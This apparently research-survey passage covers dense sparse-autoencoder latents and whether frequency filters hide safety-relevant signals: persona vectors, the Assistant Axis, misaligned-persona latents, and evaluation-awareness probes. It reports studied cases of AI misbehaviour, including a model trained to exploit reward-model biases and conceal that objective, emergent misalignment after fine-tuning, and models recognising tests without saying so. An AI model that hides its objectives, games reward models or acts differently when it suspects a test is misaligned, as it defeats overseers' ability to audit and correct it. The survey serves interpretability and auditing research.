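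To test whether parts of speech predict when dense latents fire, the team ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with grammatical labels. No single category predicted firing well. The best predictor grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words", and it scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. One latent in layer 2 fired on meaningful words, while its antipodal partner fired on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

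Alphabet latents influence the first letter of the model's next token. One of them has a density of 16%, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The test found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25. Only 21 of them were dense, but they made up 20% of the dense latents in that SAE.

The principal-component class is the least informative. One pair of latents usually accounts for most of the direction along which activations vary the most, but these latents have no obvious meaning. Making the SAE larger or less sparse did not remove them or add many more.

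### A dense signal for confidence

The nullspace latents provide the clearest evidence that the model uses a dense signal. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the stream barely affect these scores. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lay in the space they span. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents at layer 25. Of the rest, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of the dense latents in the SAE.

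A direction that hardly affects the scores would seem useless, but it can act through normalisation. Before applying $W_U$, the model divides the vector by its overall size. Suppose the vector is $y + n$, where $n$ is perpendicular to $y$ and lies in the directions that $W_U$ nearly ignores. Leaving out some learned scaling, the scores are roughly

$$\frac{W_U\,y}{\sqrt{\left(\|y\|^2 + \|n\|^2\right)/d}},$$

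where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A larger $n$ adds almost nothing on top but increases the bottom, so all of the scores shrink towards zero. The model then spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, which means that its prediction has higher entropy, or less confidence.

Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism on 10,000 tokens of web text. They set the residual stream's value along a latent's direction to a constant, which removes any information that direction carried, and measured the change in entropy. Some nullspace latents had much larger effects than 50 random control latents. Replacing the values along one antipodal pair lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts. This effect shrank greatly when the team froze the scale that normalisation divides by, which is strong evidence that the pair works through normalisation. The pair's activation also closely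 followed the model's entropy from token to token. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect, so the explanation doesn't cover the whole class.

Someone reading text examples could easily have dismissed this pair as noise, because the latents in this class don't fire on any recognisable kind of word and mostly promote odd tokens that were rare in training. Their role only becomes clear from an intervention. This matters for filters based on labels as well as frequency, because a general property of the model's state, such as its confidence, need not correspond to anything visible in the text.

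### Latents that follow the current topic

Of the latents in this study, the context-binding ones come closest to a signal about the whole situation. They fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. To find such latents, Sun and colleagues compared the average length of each latent's runs with $1/(1-\rho)$, the average expected if it fired at random with the same density $\rho$. For example, a latent that fires at random on half of all tokens would have runs of two tokens on average.

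Within a single document, these latents seem specific. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos, and its antipodal partner fired on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. The team also asked a language model to explain one of these latents from five examples at a time. Its explanations were specific when all five examples came from the same document (such as childhood trauma and its effects on mental health) and vague when they came from different documents (such as lists of related items).

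Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may work as a register, a slot that holds whichever idea is current in the text. To test this, they gave the model documents of at least 400 tokens and had it continue each one three times, once without steering and once steered towards each latent of a pair. To steer, they removed the residual stream's existing component along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached earlier in that document. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first latent, closer to those that had activated its partner, or unclear. The score is the share of changed verdicts that changed in the intended direction.

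Two of the pairs scored 81.5% and 76.5%. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with passages from the same document, and 53% to 80% unclear when the passages came from other documents.

The steering result is good evidence that these directions affect what the model writes about. The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence for registers, because a continuation about casinos is unlikely to resemble a passage about healthcare even if the latent stands for some abstract property that both share. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a property. Either way, the usual labelling method pools top examples from many documents, which would make such a latent look meaningless.

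### Changes from layer to layer

The share of latents that are dense is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23. It fluctuates in the first few layers, where part-of-speech latents hover around the 10% threshold, and rises in the last two, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear.

The team also compared the subspaces that the dense latents span at different layers, this time counting only latents with a density above 0.2. They measured the typical angle between subspaces, where 0° means the two largely coincide and 90° means they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Random sets of sparser latents had angles near 90° between all layers.

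A signal along one of the middle-layer directions can therefore stay close to that direction through a dozen layers. A model could use such a direction to keep general information available to many later computations, though the angles alone don't show that it does.

### Dense features in a transcoder

In a short Anthropic note from April 2025, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined dense features in a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can contribute to the output of several layers. Their transcoder for a Claude model had 30 million features. They studied the ten densest and found plausible interpretations for six. These mostly involved tokens and grammar, such as content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence might end.

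Chen and Batson had expected such a large dictionary to break broad features into narrower ones. Because these ten had survived, they suspected that all of them have an interpretable role. The team asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and a plausible interpretation is weak evidence anyway. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at or near their random starting values scored about as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. Some latents in the partly frozen SAEs even seemed to represent abstract concepts. The entropy experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

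The transcoder's dense features did not form antipodal pairs. Even the two with the most nearly opposite meanings, "unlikely to end a sentence" and "possible end of a sentence or clause", had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson think the difference from SAEs comes from the task. An SAE needs a latent for each end of an axis because it has to reconstruct the residual stream. A transcoder instead predicts what the model computes from its input, and opposite inputs need not lead to opposite outputs. Pairing is thus partly a result of how SAEs represent a signal, so counting dense latents overstates the number of dense signals in the model.

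The note also gives some support for filtering, since a dense feature for commas can be real and still be of no use for investigating a model's objectives.

### The case for artefacts

Doubts about dense latents go back at least to *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs and listed frequent latents among their drawbacks. The paper cited an earlier finding that TopK SAEs have more frequent latents than Gated SAEs, and that these latents tend to be less interpretable when sparsity is low. Human raters in the study found latents from all three designs about equally interpretable, but they saw only 405 latents. Fewer than 0.06% of latents in any of the SAEs had a density above 10%, so a random sample of that size would contain a dense latent less than a quarter of the time. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about dense latents.

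The number of dense latents depends on the SAE's design, which is more serious evidence that they are artefacts. On the same activations from Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) changed only how an SAE selects which candidate latents to keep, so that rare latents with very large values no longer crowded out the others. The share of frequent latents doubled or tripled, with similar reconstruction quality.

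If dense latents corresponded directly to dense features in the model, their number shouldn't change like this. But the finding is compatible with the retraining experiment, because the model can have a dense subspace of a certain size that different SAEs cover with more or fewer latents. In that case, the subspace would be real, but the number of latents would be partly an artefact of SAE training.

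### A climate-change latent that fires on everything

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents at each of 32 layers. They found a family of latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens, and call them hyperactive. One is labelled as representing discussions of climate change, but fires on 96.67% of tokens. Another, labelled as representing accountability and oversight in institutions, fires on 93.88%.

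These labels can't accurately describe when the latents fire. A researcher who searched the labels for signs that a model was thinking about oversight would find the second latent active in almost every transcript. This is a practical reason to filter by frequency, at least where nobody has checked the labels.

It is less clear that the latents themselves are meaningless. A latent that is active everywhere could get a climate label if the text samples used for labelling happened to include climate articles. Sparse latents can get misleading labels too. Ronge and colleagues found one labelled "references to coffee" that responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Anthropic's April 2025 collection, which includes its note on dense features, also describes features that seemed to be specifically about making bombs because the examples came from too narrow a dataset. One of them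 also fired on usernames and code containing the word "bomb". A bad label shows that the labelling failed, but not what the latent represents. To learn that, someone would have to examine how the climate latent's strength varies, or intervene on it as Sun and colleagues did with the nullspace latents.

### An SAE with far too many

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared more than 600 SAEs. In a typical SAE, 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fire more than 90% of the time, or about three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,000. The most extreme case was a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, where the figure was 10.18%.

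The smallest dictionaries that Zhang and Wang list for Pythia have about 4,000 latents. Even at that size, this SAE would have about 400 latents that are nearly always on, and at least 360 active on an average token, so it is not sparse in any useful sense. Zhang and Wang call it pathological, and a failure to enforce sparsity is a more likely cause than hundreds of separate model features. A single nearly always-on latent is common, though. For most of the designs in the study, the densest latent in the median SAE fired on at least 99% of tokens. For TopK SAEs the figure was about 60%, another sign of how much the design matters.

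Zhang and Wang also measured whether the most important latents are harder to interpret. Unlike the standard automated test, their test works on latents that always fire. They sort each latent's activations into low, medium and high, show a language model one example of each along with an explanation of the latent, and ask it to put the three in order, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

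They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on each token. For the top quarter, the language model got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. When they compared latents that fire about equally often, the gap was still about two percentage points, so frequency alone doesn't explain why these latents are harder to interpret. The comparison covers a quarter of each dictionary, not just the few dense latents, but a gap this small gives little reason to treat frequent latents in general as noise.

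### Could dense latents be blends?

Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are not single signals but noisy mixtures of sparse ones. This is easy to imagine. If a latent fires whenever any of $m$ independent features is present, and each feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the latent's density is

$$\rho = 1 - (1-p)^m .$$

If each feature is independently active with probability $p = 1\%$, eleven features are enough to push the latent above a 10% cutoff, and 69 give it a density of 50%. Such a latent would look uninterpretable because it has no single meaning. Dropping it could still hide the ordinary features it combines, unless other latents also represent them.

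Experiments with artificial data support the idea that the most active latents tend to mix features. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on data whose true features they knew, and checked whether latents matched one feature, two features that must occur together, or either of two features. "Either of two" was the best match, especially for the latents with the largest share of activation. Their average correlation was 0.62 with the best such combination and 0.45 with the best single feature, compared with 0.36 and 0.27 for the other latents. However, the experiments tested a latent's share of activation, not its density.

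The retraining experiment is some evidence that blends don't fully explain dense latents. If SAEs readily made dense latents by mixing sparse features, they should have made new ones from the features that remained after the team deleted the dense subspace, but they made almost none. The sparse features in that subspace may still be unusually easy to mix, perhaps because many of them lie close together, in which case deleting it would have removed the features that form the blends.

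A dense latent could also be hard to interpret because it belongs to a dense subspace, as the reader of the DeepMind post suggested. Suppose the model has two signals, along directions $u$ and $v$, that are both present on nearly every token. An SAE can represent them with latents along $u$ and $v$, or along mixtures such as $u+v$ and $u-v$. Both choices can reconstruct the activations equally well, and sparsity gives little reason to prefer either because both signals are nearly always present. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents may therefore span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. This would explain why individual dense latents change from one training run to the next while their subspace doesn't.

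The splitting that a frequency penalty could encourage can also happen without one. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found two latents that write nearly the same thing into the residual stream but fire in different places. One fires mainly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together. Adding either direction alone to the stream made the model more likely to continue with "aim", by similar amounts on the same prompts. About a fifth of latent pairs with similar output directions fired in largely separate places, although this alone doesn't prove that the latents in each pair share one signal.

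### What the taxonomy leaves out

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and the share varies by layer. At layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet classes account for up to 60% of the dense latents, so the share explained at other layers must be lower on average. The latents seem most related to meaning in the middle layers, where the main class is context-binding, which has the least certain interpretation of the six classes. The team studied antipodal pairs in several SAEs, but nearly all of the interpretation comes from one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity level at each layer.

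None of the six classes concerns a persona, an objective or a belief about being tested. This is no evidence that such latents don't exist, because the study had almost no chance of finding them. Its tests could detect only the properties they were designed for, which didn't include these. The study used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, without the later training that gives a chat model its usual character, and ran it mainly on web pages and other published prose. A direction that separates an assistant from other characters, or a test from real use, would probably have varied little on that text. If one was active anyway, it would have ended up among the dense latents that the team couldn't explain, or in the decoder bias.

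## Are persona and hidden-objective signals always active?

Sun and colleagues were unlikely to find persona signals in a base model reading web pages. Other researchers have looked for them directly, by comparing a chat model's activations as it writes in different characters. Anthropic has studied a model that it trained to pursue a hidden objective. Some of the signals found in this work are present in every conversation tested, or in nearly every one where the model plays a role. But a signal can be present in every conversation and still fire on very few tokens, and hardly anyone has counted how many tokens these signals fire on.

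### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find one, researchers write some system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, and another language model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, and keeps a pair of answers only if one scores at least 50 out of 100 and the other below 50.

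Let $\bar h(r)$ be the average activation at some layer over all the tokens of an answer $r$. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups of answers:

$$v = \operatorname*{mean}_{r \in R^{+}} \bar h(r) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{r \in R^{-}} \bar h(r).$$

Anything equally strong in both groups cancels, so the method doesn't need a frequency filter to remove commas or chat formatting.

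In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed the trait. The effect was limited for traits the model already showed strongly, such as dependability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using persona vectors to monitor a model's character and to counteract unwanted traits it picks up in fine-tuning. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts vectors for 53 traits in the same general way.

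None of this shows how many tokens carry a trait. A signal with strength 1 on all 200 tokens of an answer contributes as much to the average as a signal with strength 20 on ten of them, but the first has a density of 100% and the second 5%. Steering doesn't show the density either if it adds the vector at every token, including those where the signal would normally be absent. Comparing vectors from different positions would help. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions, from the average over the prompt, the average over the answer and the last token of the prompt, but its experiments used only the average over the answer.

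### The Assistant Axis

A chat model normally plays one character, the helpful Assistant that its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how close a model is to this default. They had three open models play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over all tokens of the answers that expressed it well enough. The direction along which the roles varied most had evaluators and reviewers towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the evaluators' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles that the models played fully.

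Every activation vector has some extent along this axis, so the signal is always present, though its strength varies. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far. If they are right, a persona signal can be present throughout a conversation without the model carrying it forward as a stable state, because much of it may be set again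 at each turn.

One experiment tested whether drift predicts harmful behaviour. It combined 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then paired each with 440 different harmful requests as the second turn. The further a model was from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it answered harmfully in the second, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance from the Assistant therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between openings. The role itself also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

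The team then tried preventing drift. Whenever the activation $h$ fell below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis $v$, they raised it back to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

They did this at every token in several neighbouring layers, with $\tau$ close to the default Assistant's average value. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The result is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but it doesn't show at which tokens.

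The default position isn't constant over very long sessions either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding tasks and found that some drifted from their Assistant character almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual style. Lu and colleagues' conversations may have been too short to show this kind of drift in coding.

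Whether a frequency filter would affect this axis depends on the SAE. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary chats could store the usual Assistant value in its decoder bias and represent drift with a fairly rare latent, which the filter would keep. An SAE trained on a mixture of web pages and chats could form a latent for the Assistant itself, which might fire throughout every chat. Lu and colleagues worked with raw activations, so their results can't show which of these would happen.

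### Misaligned-persona latents

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for latents that changed during fine-tuning.

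Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 were active per token. They ran it on 44 test prompts and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, leaving out the system message. The score of latent $j$ was

$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{before}},$$

averaged over nine misaligned models. They took the 1,000 latents that rose most and steered the original GPT-4o with each. After adjusting the steering strength for the 40 that caused the most misaligned answers, they settled on ten. Steering positively with these latents made the original model misaligned, and steering negatively reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

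The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. In chats, it fires on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues note that many of these latents track properties shared by long stretches of a document, and that the individual tokens they fire on often have no obvious connection to the concept. This behavior resembles that of Sun and colleagues' context-binding latents.

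Their selection procedure has no density filter, and they report no densities. Even without one, latents that fire equally on both sides of the comparison score zero, as in the ranking of Ferrando and colleagues. If fine-tuning makes a latent start firing on every token, that latent scores highly, but a density cutoff measured on the fine-tuned model's answers would remove it.

The toxic persona latent would probably have survived a density cutoff measured on web text. The average latent in this SAE fires on about 0.003% of tokens, so a latent with a density of 1% would fire over 300 times as often. That seems unlikely for the toxic persona latent, which responds mainly to toxic speech and fires very little on harmless instructions. How often it fires in a misaligned model's answers is unknown. Its average activation there could rise because it fires on more tokens or more strongly on a few.

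A density cutoff is more likely to remove signals that weaken during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice, and tests whether steering them back up restores good behaviour. If such a latent is active throughout the original model's replies, a density cutoff measured on ordinary chats would remove it before anyone compared the original model with the fine-tuned one.

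There is evidence for persona directions in other models too. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports latents in Llama and Qwen models that become more active with emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5 model and added it to another model that shared only its initial training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added instead. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction itself influences behaviour.

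### Selecting latents that fire often

To study how a model represents who is speaking, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, kept latents that fire often and removed those that fire about equally in every setting. This is nearly the opposite of a frequency cutoff. They studied the chat version of Gemma 3 4B at layers 9, 17 and 22, using *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs with about 65,000 latents per layer.

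They compared three settings:

- In the Assistant setting, the model replied as itself. They wrote 100 everyday messages and varied each by 25 emotions and three targets (the model, the user or someone else), which gave 7,500 samples.
- In the Roleplay setting, the model replied to similar messages as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, which gave 30,000 samples.
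- In the Story setting, the model wrote a story in which a character expressed one of the 25 emotions. There were 200 subjects and 5,000 samples.

Each of the 42,500 samples included 50 generated tokens. The team looked for active latents at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, at "you" in the user's message, and at "I" in the reply. They defined density as the share of samples in which a latent fires at the chosen position, rather than the usual share of tokens. A latent that fires only on one newline in each 100-token sample has a density of 100% by their definition and 1% by the usual one.

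They applied three filters:

1. They dropped sporadic latents. At the five tokens between turns, a latent had to fire in at least 40% of samples. The reasoning is that an SAE often splits one feature into two or three latents. If it splits a feature that is always present into 2.5 latents on average, each fires in about 1/2.5, or 40%, of samples. For "you" and "I", which often occur twice in a sample, the equivalent figure is $1 - (1 - 0.4)^2 = 64\%$, and they set the threshold at 60%.
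2. They dropped uniform latents, which fire about equally often in the Assistant setting, in each of the four roles and in the Story setting.
3. They dropped latents that depended on the exact wording of the instructions. They rephrased "You are" as "Respond as", for example, and required a latent to stay active in at least 40% of samples. They didn't apply this filter at "you" and "I".

The paper describes the first threshold as a share of the whole dataset, but it must have been applied within each setting, because one of the surviving latents fires in every Story sample and no others, and Story samples make up only 12% of the dataset.

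At the three layers, 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 latents were active at the chosen positions. The procedure removed more than 99% of them, leaving 108, 225 and 196. These final counts also reflect a fourth step, in which the team steered with each latent and kept it only if a language model found a consistent effect on the output.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many latents each step removed, but one control experiment allows a rough estimate. Danilov and colleagues put random directions through the steering test, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed at the three layers. If real latents passed at the same rates, about 150, 375 and 490 of them would have reached the test, and the three filters together would have removed 98% to 99% of all latents. There is no way to tell how many of these the uniformity filter removed, and it is the filter most likely to remove a safety-relevant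 signal.

### What the uniformity filter could hide

The filter uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If a latent fires in a share $\rho_i$ of samples in category $i$, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}.$$

$H$ ranges from 0 for a latent that fires in only one category to 1 for a latent that fires equally often in all six. The filter removes every latent with $H$ above 0.95. The entropies below follow from the densities that Danilov and colleagues list for three of the remaining latents.

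| Effect when steered | Assistant | Four roles | Story | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager assistant | 82.5% | 2.3–16.8% | 2.2% | 0.60 |
| Comforts and validates the user | 99.7% | 99.5–100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Describes itself as an AI or language model | 94.9% | 47.0–98.9% | 21.1% | 0.949 |

The latent for comforting the user fires in nearly every Assistant and Roleplay sample. The filter keeps it only because the dataset also includes Story samples, without which its entropy would be 1. The latent for being an AI came even closer to removal. Its entropy would have exceeded the 0.95 cutoff if it had fired in 22.1% of Story samples instead of 21.1%.

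The filter therefore keeps an always-active signal only if one of the settings lacks it. If the model represented all of these conversations as tests, a latent for this would fire in every category, and the filter would remove it along with latents for punctuation. It would also remove a latent for an objective that influenced the model in every role. Danilov and colleagues were looking for differences between speakers, so it made sense to remove what all speakers share, but the same filter would be wrong for an audit.

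### How many tokens carry a persona?

Danilov and colleagues found several latents linked to the Assistant's traits and identity among those that survived. Most of these also fire when the model plays a role, but hardly ever in stories. The team concludes that a roleplay persona is built on top of the Assistant and doesn't replace it. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, they also found latents linked to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character rather than as an Assistant describing one.

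Two of these latents in Gemma provide the best evidence on how many tokens a persona signal covers. One fires mainly at a single newline between turns, so it is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens. It appears in 90.8% to 100% of Roleplay samples but only 7.7% of Assistant samples. When it fires, it is about equally strong in both, so it works roughly like a switch. The other stays active continuously through parts of a character's speech, covering 21% to 43% of tokens. Steering with either latent changes how fully the model adopts a character, and steering both negatively together has the strongest effect.

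A model doesn't need to represent its character at every token, because attention can carry a signal from one newline to the rest of the reply. The first latent would pass a 10% cutoff but might not pass a 2% cutoff.

The second latent would fail all three cutoffs on Roleplay text, but it fires in only 4.3% of Assistant samples. If it fires on the same share of tokens in those samples as in Roleplay text, its density on Assistant text is between about 0.9% and 1.8%, so it would pass the 10% and 2% cutoffs. This latent is a real counterpart to the invented one in the first section.

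The default Assistant can also enter this mode without anyone asking it to play a role. When users expressed stress, the second latent fired in 23% of samples, and the replies sometimes became theatrical. In a small follow-up experiment with emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode in its first reply. Llama's equivalent latent started at zero and reached its usual roleplay level by the fourth turn, so an analysis of single replies would have missed it.

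### A hidden objective that is active in every chat

The clearest example of an always-present safety signal comes from a model with a hidden objective. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing these biases and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained the model not to admit to this objective.

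Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data. The fastest team used an SAE, and the work took one researcher 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active latents, which led them to the documents about the biases. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for similar text located these documents just as well. But the SAE helped where search failed. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, latents for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking.

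Anthropic's interpretability team studied how the objective worked and published the results in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and used it to draw attribution graphs, which trace how active features contribute to a particular output token. One feature represented the reward-model biases. In text like the pretraining data, it fired almost only on passages about the biases or the fictional study that described them.

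In chats, however, the feature was active whatever the subject. The team took 100 short questions and statements and formatted each as a message from a human to an assistant. The feature was active on all 100. When they removed the formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were active on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the formatted prompts, and on no more than 3% of the unformatted ones.

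The attribution graphs suggest this is because the bias features received most of their input from features for the Human/Assistant format and for AI, not from the topic of the conversation. Anthropic describes the knowledge as "baked into" the model's representation of the Assistant. The topic determined which behaviour followed. After the model wrote a poem, for example, the bias features and poetry features together led it to add an unrequested verse about the poem. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%.

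The objective had less influence on some other behaviours. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from a direct habit of suggesting chocolate in recipes, which didn't pass through the bias features. Steering against those features still changed its answer to vegetables. The influence of an always-present signal can therefore vary widely between behaviours.

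Danilov and colleagues' uniformity filter would probably have removed the main bias feature. All of their settings use the chat format, so the feature would fire in all six categories and have an entropy close to 1. Anthropic's team could see that the feature was unusual because they compared chats with the same text outside the chat format.

This is one artificial model, trained on many documents about its own objective. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated text, so an objective learned more gradually might not be active so uniformly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but used a different method to teach it to exploit the biases. They then summed each SAE latent's activation on the assistant token over many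 prompts and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One was active where the model was exploiting a bias, such as when it wrote needless decimal places or recommended a film.

The latent in the replication thus seems to be active when the behaviour occurs, not all the time. But it must also be active on the assistant token for at least some prompts, or it wouldn't have reached the top 20. It also fires on chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't a clean representation of the objective. The SAE came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no latent for an objective the model learned later.

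### Which signals would a cutoff have removed?

Anthropic's team reports the share of prompts in which the bias features are active, but not the share of tokens, so we can't tell how dense the features are. Suppose a feature is active in every chat, and the average chat has 200 tokens. If it fires only on the token that introduces the Assistant's turn, its density is 0.5% and it passes all three cutoffs, but if it fires on every token of the reply, it fails all three.

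| Signal | Density reported? | Text studied | Effect of a 1%, 2% or 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | No, only averages over answers | Answers with and without a trait | Unknown |
| Assistant Axis | No, only average strength | Roleplay and simulated chats | Unknown |
| Toxic persona latent | No | 44 test prompts, web text and chats | Probably none on web text; unknown on misaligned answers |
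| Immersion latent at a newline | 1–3% of tokens | Emotional chats, roleplay and stories | Passes 10%; borderline at 2%; at or above 1% |
| Immersion latent in speech | 21–43% of tokens | Same | All three remove it on roleplay; 10% and 2% probably keep it on Assistant text |
| Main reward-bias feature | No, only 100% of chat prompts | 100 short prompts | Probably none on web text; unknown on chats |
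| Latent in the Llama replication | No | Chats and synthetic documents | Unknown |

OpenAI's SAE and Anthropic's transcoder were both trained on pretraining text and only later applied to chats. This may have helped the researchers find these signals. The reward-bias feature is rare in pretraining text, so the transcoder could represent it separately. If Anthropic had trained the transcoder only on this model's chats, the bias term could have absorbed some or all of a feature active in every chat.

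## Is evaluation awareness an always-active signal?

Evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, is one part of situational awareness, the model's broader knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. Several teams have found directions in activations that separate tests from ordinary use, and steering along some of them changes models' behavior. But most of these teams read activations at a single token per prompt or average them over many tokens, which doesn't show how much of a transcript carries the signal. Researchers also disagree about whether the directions reflect a belief about being tested or only the format of test questions.

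### What models write and what they encode

Developers usually measure verbalized evaluation awareness. A second language model reads the tested model's written reasoning and flags any statement that the situation looks like a test. Anthropic and OpenAI include the rate of such statements in the system cards they publish with new models (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

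A low rate of mentions is ambiguous, because a model may recognise tests without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A question about testing itself suggests a test, however, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to read activations instead.

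The standard tool for that is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with verbalization in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from activations at the last token of 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every model's probe separated an honesty benchmark from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's benchmark answers showed no verbalized awareness, and the probe scores barely predicted which answers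 did. The rank correlation between probe scores and verbalization stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions.

The rarity of verbalization explains part of this. If only 5% of answers score above zero, even a perfect probe could reach a rank correlation of at most about 0.4. The result still shows that a probe and a reader of the model's reasoning would flag largely different prompts.

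### Anthropic's contrastive prompts

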